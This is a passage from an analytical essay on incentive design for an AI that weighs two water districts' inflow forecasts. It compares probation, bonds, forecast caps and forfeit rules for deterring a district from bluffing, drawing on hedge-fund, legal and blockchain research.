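| Time since the coin-flip week | A did not bluff | Bluff succeeded | Bluff failed | Bluff, average |
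|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| One year | 0.240 | 0.385 | 0.100 | 0.243 |
| Two years | 0.474 | 0.641 | 0.100 | 0.371 |
| Four years | 0.880 | 0.935 | 0.128 | 0.532 |

Bluffing still benefits A if A cares only about the coming weeks. After a year, bluffing and honesty leave A about equally well off, and after two years A is clearly better off if it was honest. With an ordinary truncating floor, the bluff could never have reduced A's weight.

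Probation therefore deters a district that expects to be right in the future, but does little to deter one that expects never to know more than B. Such a district gains 0.080 if its first bluff succeeds, and if the bluff fails, it loses only the chance to earn influence it did not expect to earn.

Even this district cannot keep bluffing profitably. When B's probabilities are correct, the ratio of A's weight to B's stays the same on average whatever A claims, so bluffing has at most a 1 in 50 chance of multiplying that ratio by 50. After its first failure, A therefore has at most a 2% chance of ever bluffing its way back to a recorded weight of 0.10, whereas a truncating floor would give it a fresh start every week.

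### Gambling and giving up

A principal whose recorded weight is far below the floor has little reason to forecast well. If A makes honest claims for a year after its failed bluff, its recorded weight rises from 0.002 to about 0.006, and its actual influence remains 0.10. Better gauges might shorten the wait, but A would pay for them now and gain no extra influence for years, so it may stop maintaining its gauges.

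A may also gamble. Another failed claim would lower its record without reducing its present influence, while six bold claims that proved correct would restore its position in six weeks. Bluffing on coin flips is a poor bet, but the alternative is almost four years of careful work. A district with a longer history of errors is worse off. After the year of mistaken claims described earlier, A would need about nine years of honest forecasts at the same pace to return to 0.10.

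The AI could prevent such hopeless cases by never letting the recorded weight fall below, say, 0.02. Three straight claims of 0.99 that come true would then end A's probation. After a failure, A would return to 0.02 and could try again, so a district bluffing on coin flips would succeed after 14 weeks on average. An honest district with forecasts of 0.60 would typically need about a year. The lower limit gives A a chance to recover, but it rewards gambling more than patient forecasting.

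A fixed term avoids this race. The AI could withhold any influence above the floor for 26 weeks after a large miss and then reset the record to 0.10. A could not shorten the term by making risky claims, but careful forecasts would not shorten it either. A would therefore need some other reason to keep its gauges in order, such as a small payment for accuracy during the term.

### Why delay does not separate skill from luck

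The districts might also make A wait for any extra influence, in the hope that a lucky run will end first. Investors have tried this with fund managers, and *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows why it fails.

A hedge fund manager typically charges 1–2% of the fund each year and takes 20% of any profit above a benchmark. A manager with no skill can fake that profit by selling what amounts to insurance against an unlikely event. The premiums look like good returns until the event happens and wipes out the fund. Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can copy any record of excess returns this way without knowing how a skilled manager produced it. The chance of success is at least 1 divided by the product of the yearly growth factors. To show returns 10% above the benchmark, the manager needs to accept at most a 1 in 11 chance of ruin each year, and so has at least a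 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%, chance of lasting ten years. Investors get the same result whether the manager is a fraud or sincerely believes in the strategy.

Suppose the manager receives the 20% bonus only at the end of the tenth year. A fund that began with $100 million and survived would have grown to $352 million, and the bonus would be $43.3 million. The expected bonus is about $16.7 million, because the fund may crash first. Foster and Young give $43.3 million as the expected bonus, but their formula calculates what a manager receives if the fund survives. The delay is still a weak deterrent, because the manager also collects yearly fees and because the fake returns increase the final payment in the same proportion as the risk of ruin makes it less likely.

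A's claims about floods could work like the fake insurance. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 1% every week, and B says so, while A says a flood is impossible. There is a 59% chance of a year without a flood, after which the ratio of A's weight to B's would be 69% higher and A's weight would be 0.158. If the districts hold back A's reward until the end of the year and the floor protects A when a flood comes, A's expected weight is 0.134 for a claim based on no knowledge. Waiting two years makes a clean record less likely but increases the reward for it.

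#### Clawbacks and money in escrow

A clawback, which takes back earlier rewards after a later failure, is not enough by itself. If it can recover only bonuses, a manager with no skill risks nothing of their own and still profits whenever the crash comes late. It would be even less effective against A, because the AI can return A's weight to 0.10 after a flood but cannot recover the water A received while its weight was higher.

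Foster and Young also find that requiring managers to own part of the fund does not deter the unskilled, because the ratio of an unskilled manager's expected final wealth to a skilled one's is the same as the ratio of their earnings without the stake. They think the best remedy in theory is enforceable penalties, backed by the manager's money held in escrow until the end. But any penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers who are indifferent to risk also keeps out skilled managers.

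For example, suppose both kinds of manager must put 10 in escrow for ten years, measured relative to the benchmark. A skilled manager could have multiplied that money by 2.59 by investing it, so the job is worth taking only if the fees exceed 15.9. An unskilled manager has a 38.6% chance of collecting the fees and a 61.4% chance of losing the 10, so the job is also worth taking only if the fees exceed 15.9.

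This last result applies less directly to water districts, because it depends on the skilled manager giving up unusually high returns on the money in escrow. Skill at forecasting inflow does not help a district invest its savings, so an accurate district and a careless one give up the same return on a deposit. The accurate district loses its deposit less often, so a deposit can separate the two. Delay alone still cannot separate them, because it never takes anything the floor protects.

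As a remedy, Foster and Young advise skilled managers to reveal more about their strategies and to give investors verifiable information about risk. In the reservoir case, a year without floods is very weak evidence that A was right to call floods impossible. B could learn much more from a record of the model A ran, the rainfall data it used and the largest storm it considered, and could examine that record before the flood came.

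#### Adjusting how much a principal controls

Sylvain Chassang's *Calibrated Incentive Contracts* (2013) partly answers this pessimism. Chassang starts with a simple contract in which the manager shares losses as well as gains. This contract is not feasible because most managers could not pay their share of a large loss. Chassang's alternative requires no such payment. It adjusts the manager's rewards and how much money the manager controls as the record develops, so that over a long period the results come close to those of the simple contract. This guarantee does not depend on how returns behave from one period to the next.

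The method limits what an unskilled manager can cost the investor without identifying that manager in advance. This resembles the Influence Limiter, where an unproven rater controls very little. But both methods must be able to cut a poor performer's control to almost nothing. With a floor of 0.10, the AI can adjust only the part of A's influence above the floor, so the guarantee would cover only that part.

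### Escaping a bad record

A principal can avoid probation if it can leave and return under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* modelled this for AI agents that sell services. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined the problem using records of real payments between AI agents and the services they buy. Anyone can open an account in these markets, and a seller can make itself look popular by creating fake customers who pay it. *Anduin* cites an estimate that manipulating a typical seller's reputation costs $0.0027.

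Their remedy counts a recommendation only if it comes through sellers whom the buyer already pays, so a fake customer has to spend real money with those sellers before its choices count. Ramji and colleagues tested this on 66 million payments worth $6.1 million by simulating attacks on the recommendations of 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers spent, about 23 times as much as under a standard rule that recommends what similar customers have bought.

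A community loses something in finding its dishonest members, even when it knows who everyone is. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) studies people who can do one another favours but often cannot tell whether a favour took place. If Bob receives no benefit, Alice may have done nothing, or she may have helped and been unlucky. Christiano's protocol gradually steers honest users away from those who exploit them. For each dishonest user, the honest ones together lose at most an amount of order k^(2/3) over k interactions per person. No protocol can guarantee a loss smaller than order √k, because the honest users need that much experience to distinguish dishonesty from bad luck. The protocol assumes verifiable identities, since a dishonest user could otherwise return under a new name and cause the loss again.

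A new identity can have more influence than an old one with an average record. X's model treats a contributor with few ratings as politically neutral until further ratings indicate otherwise. Goyal and colleagues point out that ratings from apparently neutral people have the most effect on a note's estimated quality.

A floor makes the problem worse, because if A split in two, each half could claim its own floor and neither would have a bad record. The agreement should therefore divide the original floor between any successors and pass A's recorded weight on to them. Water districts cannot vanish as easily as online accounts, since they own canals and serve known farms, but governments do merge and reorganise them. A district with new engineers might fairly ask for a new record, and an independent reviewer could grant one after checking that the forecasting methods had changed.

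### Suspended votes at the United Nations

Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country can lose influence without losing its membership. It loses its vote in the General Assembly if its unpaid contributions equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years. The Assembly may still let it vote if it failed to pay because of conditions beyond its control.

This goes further than probation, because the country loses its whole vote and not just the part above a guaranteed minimum. A similar rule for the reservoir would suspend A's floor. The Charter's rule is easier to justify, since unpaid dues are a matter of record and a country can end the suspension by paying enough of them. A cannot undo a missed forecast, and the miss alone does not show that A was careless. If the districts wanted to suspend the floor, they could reserve that penalty for something A can put right, such as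 refusing to hand over its gauge data.

The excuse for inability would be useful even under ordinary probation. If a storm destroyed A's gauges and A's next forecasts were badly wrong, leaving those weeks out of the record would spare A years of recovery for an accident. A would then have a reason to blame every large miss on broken equipment, so the districts should require it to report the damage before the week's inflow is known. The General Assembly votes on excuses, but with only two districts a vote would leave the decision to B, which gains whenever A's record stays low. An outside engineer could inspect the gauges instead.

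## Combining the remedies without abolishing the floor

Probation does not lower District A's floor, but it hardly deters a district that never expects to rise above the floor. The floor guarantees A an influence of 0.10 whatever its record, while deterring a reckless claim requires that A lose something it values after a miss. If A values only its influence, it has nothing to lose at the floor, so the districts must apparently give up either the guarantee or the deterrence.

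### What a district at the floor can still lose

The last premise is false if A values anything else. A bond takes money or water, and probation takes time and the chance of influence above the floor. A cap instead reduces what A can gain from a false claim, so a smaller penalty, or none, is enough to deter it.

A cap on A's forecasts leaves the floor in place, because the floor guarantees how much weight the AI gives A's welfare, not how much it believes A's claims. Probation also preserves the floor. A compulsory bond does so only while A can pay it, because if a district must post a deposit to be heard, its floor depends on its savings.

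Influence can serve as the stake if the guaranteed part is not wagered. The districts could give A a fixed 0.10 and divide the other 0.90 according to a separate record, using the update that Freeman and colleagues designed. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains that experts stay truthful under such updates because the updates are linear in the loss, and adding a fixed 0.10 does not change that.

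Suppose A's share of that record is 0.05, so its total influence is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145. In the coin-flip week, with quadratic loss and a step size of 0.5, claiming 0.99 lowers A's expected influence to 0.140. As Freeman and colleagues point out, an expert's weight under their update comes close to zero only after a long run of bad forecasts, so A always has some influence to lose. But that amount can become very small. If A's share of the record fell to 0.005, the same bluff would lower its expected influence by only about 0.0005. A must also start with more than its guaranteed minimum, and the design doesn't address its wish to change this week's release.

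### A bluffing district and a sincere one

Suppose A claims 0.90 every week when the true chance of high inflow is 0.50, and B says 0.50. A may be bluffing, or its engineers may believe 0.90 because of a faulty snow sensor. Each week starts with A at the floor, and the districts use the graded bond, which charges A the gap between the floor and its unprotected weight. If inflow is high, A's weight rises to 0.167. If not, its unprotected weight falls to 0.022, so A forfeits 0.078. The charge averages 0.039 of weight a week whether A is bluffing or sincere.

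A bluffing district calculates that its expected weight after the forfeit is 0.094, compared with 0.100 for an honest claim, so it stops bluffing and forfeits nothing. The sincere district expects to miss only one week in ten. It calculates an expected weight of 0.152 after the forfeit, so it keeps claiming 0.90, and a deposit worth 0.50 of weight lasts about 13 weeks. The bond deters the bluffer, but the district that made an honest error loses its deposit, which recreates the loss the floor was meant to prevent.

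The sincere district gains influence worth an average of 0.033 a week from its hits, but it cannot use that influence to refill its deposit. If the districts instead added the value of each hit to the deposit, the deposit would shrink by only about 0.006 a week and last about 86 weeks. Someone, presumably B, would have to fund those additions.

Blume and colleagues simulated a market in which a trader similarly loses wealth through a sincere mistake. Two traders insure each other against swings in income between two equally likely states. One knows the true odds, while the other believes one state has a probability of 0.55. After 100 periods, the mistaken trader's wealth has fallen on average by about three years' income. He still expects to prosper and blames bad luck for his losses.

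They also compared restrictions on trading. A transaction tax slows the loss of wealth, while a borrowing limit caps it. In the worst case they considered, the borrowing limit helped the worse-off trader as much as a permanent 20% rise in consumption would, and the tax helped as much as a rise of about 14%. The tax also slowed the recovery of traders who had lost money.

Without a floor, Freeman and colleagues' update resembles the tax. With a step size of 0.12, the sincere district's weight would typically fall from 0.10 to about 0.04 after one year and below 0.02 after two. A floor resembles the borrowing limit because it caps the loss, but a bond that A must keep refilling removes that cap.

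Unlike the simulated traders, whose beliefs never change, A can learn. If its 0.90 claims were sound, the chance of six or more misses in 13 weeks would be less than one in 1,000. A should therefore suspect its sensor before the deposit runs out, and the charges give it a reason to pay for repairs. But a cautious district may repeat B's number to avoid any charge. *Incentives Don't Solve Blockchain's Problems* (2019) makes a similar objection to blockchain rules that punish every wrong choice. Such rules punish unlucky participants along with cheats, and they discourage cautious people while increasing the power of those willing to take risks.

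Probation costs the sincere district no money and lets it keep its 0.10. However, its recorded weight typically falls by 40% a week relative to B's. If A repaired the sensor after 13 weeks and then made honest claims of 0.60 against B's 0.50, its record would take more than six years to return to 0.10. The districts could shorten this by letting A start a new record once an engineer has confirmed the repair.

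### Cap first, then size the bond

A cap can make the bond easier on the sincere district. If the AI caps A's claims at 0.60, it treats both the bluffer's 0.99 and the sincere district's 0.90 as 0.60.

| | No cap | Claims clipped at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight gained when a bluff of 0.99 succeeds | 0.080 | 0.018 |
| Forfeit needed to cancel that gain in a coin-flip week | 0.080 | 0.018 |
| Sincere district's average weekly charge under the graded bond | 0.039 | 0.009 |
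| Time a deposit worth 0.50 lasts the sincere district | 13 weeks | 54 weeks |

The forfeit needed to deter the bluff falls by more than three-quarters, and the sincere district's deposit lasts about four times as long. But the AI also discounts sound claims of 0.90.

The districts should set the cap before the forfeit. If they fixed a flat forfeit of 0.080 and added the cap later, A would face a penalty sized for a gain it could no longer make, and would still do better by withholding modest evidence. With a forfeit of 0.018 instead, an honest claim of 0.60 gives A slightly more than 0.103, compared with 0.100 for repeating B's 0.50, so A does better by sharing what it knows.

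Legal theory also supports keeping the penalty close to the gain. Cooter and Porat (2024), in *Disgorgement for Accidents*, argue that the smallest liability that deters carelessness takes away what the injurer expected to gain from it. Cooter (1998), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, recommends that courts typically impose the minimum punishment needed to deter. If a cap reduces A's gain, it also reduces the smallest bond needed to deter A.

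A cap is needed even when a principal has a good record. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising payments in AI markets, warns that a buyer that sets payments directly from a seller's reputation score can put an arbitrarily large sum at risk, because the score doesn't limit the loss.

Using both remedies also makes sense because they fail for different reasons. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, compares rules set in advance with liability after an accident. The regulator lacks perfect information, while injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full. He concludes that using both is generally an advantage. Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that the models supporting this view depend crucially on a particular assumption. The reservoir case has both of Shavell's problems, since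 the AI does not know how good A's evidence is and A may not be able to pay.

A cap is less helpful when A wants to change the release. Suppose B still gains 2 from a release in a wet week, but A's stake, the value to A of holding water in a dry week, varies. Without a cap, a false claim of 0.01 changes the decision when A's stake is between about 9 and 18. Above 18, the AI holds the water even if A is honest. If the AI treats every claim below 0.40 as 0.40, a lie works only when the stake is between 15 and 18. The cap makes successful lies rarer, but deterring the most tempting one still requires a bond of about 18. The districts therefore need a separate charge that rises with the value of the water at stake.

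#### When the deposit runs out

A district that has lost its deposit can lie without penalty unless the AI changes how it treats that district's claims. The AI could cap each claim at the level the remaining deposit can cover. In the coin-flip example, a deposit worth 0.057 of weight covers the graded charge for a failed claim of 0.80, and one worth 0.018 covers a claim of 0.60. With no deposit, every claim from A would count as the baseline of 0.50. A bluff would then gain nothing, but the AI would still give A's welfare a weight of 0.10.

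This caps the sincere district's loss, because A never has to post another deposit to keep its floor. The AI could keep scoring the forecasts it ignores and widen the range again after a good run. Meanwhile, it would lose the evidence from a poor but well-informed district, so A would still need a way to request an inspection when it sees a danger.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) combines similar elements for AI agents. It sets agents' spending limits according to their audited robustness, and suggests that they deposit computing resources, which they would forfeit if demoted to a lower tier. It leaves the detailed enforcement rules to future work, so it offers no evidence that the combination deters anyone.

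### Charging once for the same miss

In that design, an agent can lose both its tier and its deposit after one failure. A single miss could similarly leave A with a forfeit, a lower record and a narrower range for its next claims. The graded charge already leaves A no better off than it would have been without a floor that week. If the miss also stays on its record, A is penalized for it again later.

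Courts face this problem when a wrongdoer has also lost business or reputation. Cooter and Porat (2001), in *Should Courts Deduct Nonlegal Sanctions from Damages?*, recommend that courts subtract such losses from the damages to avoid deterring people too much. If deterring a bluff takes a loss worth 0.080 and A will lose 0.050 through probation, the forfeit should be 0.030. A's loss from probation may be hard to measure, so the districts could adopt a simpler rule. After each miss, they would either charge A and reset its record to 0.10, or leave the record low and charge nothing.

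Some designs make penalties build on one another. In the *TRUST* auditing system, an auditor's reputation score moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after a vote that agrees with the consensus and a tenth of the way towards 0 after one that does not. Huang and colleagues propose a formula in which a lower score raises the chance of slashing. If an honest auditor erred 30% of the time, the score would settle at about 0.7, and each error would then carry a higher risk of slashing than it would for an auditor with a perfect record. The extra penalty is reasonable if a poor record indicates cheating, but A's poor record may be due to a broken sensor.

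### Where the forfeits go

Suppose A forfeits 10 for a false claim that lost B 2. If B receives all 10, it ends up 8 better off than if A had told the truth, which gives B a reason to contest gauge readings. If an unfounded dispute costs B 1 and succeeds one time in five, an award of 10 brings B 2 on average, so the dispute is worth starting. An award of 2 would bring only 0.40 on average, which is less than the dispute costs.

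Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, separate what the defendant pays from what the plaintiff receives. A high payment keeps the defendant careful, and a lower award discourages lawsuits. Choi and Sanchirico (2002), in *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?*, reach a different conclusion after considering how the amounts at stake affect each side's effort in a case. If defendant A stands to lose 10 and plaintiff B to gain only 2, A may spend far more on lawyers and engineers than B does. This imbalance matters most for rules that require proof of fault, and much less for a charge that depends only on an agreed gauge.

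Blockchains that pay out forfeited stakes have the same problem. EigenLayer, a system on Ethereum, lets services slash the stakes of the operators who work for them. EigenCloud's documentation page *Redistribution* acknowledges that letting a service redirect the money generally creates an incentive to slash. Services cannot change the recipient after setup, and slashed stakes cannot be cleared for seven days. The page also advises services to allow time for a veto. *Risks of an in-protocol redistribution design*, a post on EigenLayer's forum, explains how payouts increase the reward for corrupting whoever decides on slashing. An attacker can take only the assets that the service protects if the system destroys forfeited stakes, but may be able to take the stakes as well if the system pays them out.

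Paying whoever exposes a false claim can weaken the penalty. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) points out that a cheat's allies can submit a valid challenge and win back part of the deposit. Its model therefore includes a rule that pays challengers a fraction of the deposit and destroys the rest. If the rule destroys half of a deposit of 10, A and its ally together lose at least 5, even if the ally collects the other half.

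The judge may also have an interest in the result. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) has both sides post bonds and divides the loser's bond among the winner, the jurors and the platform, so the jurors can be paid whoever loses. If only A posted a bond, the same rule would reward jurors only for finding A at fault. Requiring B to post a bond for each dispute would correct this and discourage weak accusations.

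The districts could pay B its measured loss of 2 and spend the other 8 on shared gauges. But if A received half the benefit of the gauges, its real penalty would be only 6. The forfeit would have to rise to 18 to bring the real penalty back to 10. Sending the 8 to an unrelated public fund avoids this, provided neither district controls the fund.

### Who sets the numbers

In EigenLayer, each service sets its own slashing conditions, and EigenCloud makes operators responsible for understanding them before they join. An operator that dislikes the terms can work for another service. A has only one reservoir, so B should not be able to set the terms alone.

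Blume and colleagues imagine a planner who chooses the market's restrictions before knowing what each trader will believe or who will be right. They compare this with John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing their place in it. In their main version, the planner judges each restriction by how the worse-off trader does in the worst case. The best borrowing limit in their example is 36% of a year's income, slightly more than the 33% that traders with correct, shared beliefs would need to borrow. The districts could likewise set the cap just wide enough for the strongest claims their past data could have supported.

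They should agree on these numbers before the first forecast and apply the same formulas to both districts. But District A already knows it has less money and less weight, so an outside reviewer should check how the rules would affect a poor district that was sincerely wrong. Any later change should take effect only after a district has had time to withdraw its deposit.

The districts cannot use the simulations to decide how large a bond to require. Blume and colleagues say the most important limitation of their analysis is that it leaves out incentive effects, and a floor causes trouble because it changes incentives.

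### The remedies compared

The table shows how the reservoir districts might use each remedy. The last row combines a cap with a bond sized to the gain still possible under the cap.

| Remedy | What it takes | What it must observe | Whom it wrongly burdens | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bond | A fixed sum after a large miss | The claim and the outcome | Accurate districts that have bad luck | A stays just below the trigger, or cannot pay |
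| Graded bond | A sum that grows with A's error relative to B's | Both claims, the outcome and what weight is worth to A | Districts that are sincerely wrong | The deposit runs out, and small lies still tip close decisions |
| Slashing for a proved fault | Most or all of the deposit | Signed forecasts or a reliable log | Careful districts with incomplete records | A private belief leaves no proof |
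| Clipped forecasts | The reach of A's claims | The claim and an independent baseline | Districts with strong, sound evidence | The AI may ignore a rare warning, and A can still overstate its stakes |
| Common scale for utilities | The force of large stated stakes | Each district's best and worst outcomes | Districts with more to lose | A can exaggerate within the scale |
| Probation | Time and influence above the floor | A long record tied to one identity | Districts that have corrected an honest error | A district that never expects to rise has little to fear |
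| Cap with a matching bond | Some reach and a smaller sum | The claims, the outcome, a baseline and A's possible gain | Poor districts with good evidence | Deterring a lie about the release can still take a large bond |
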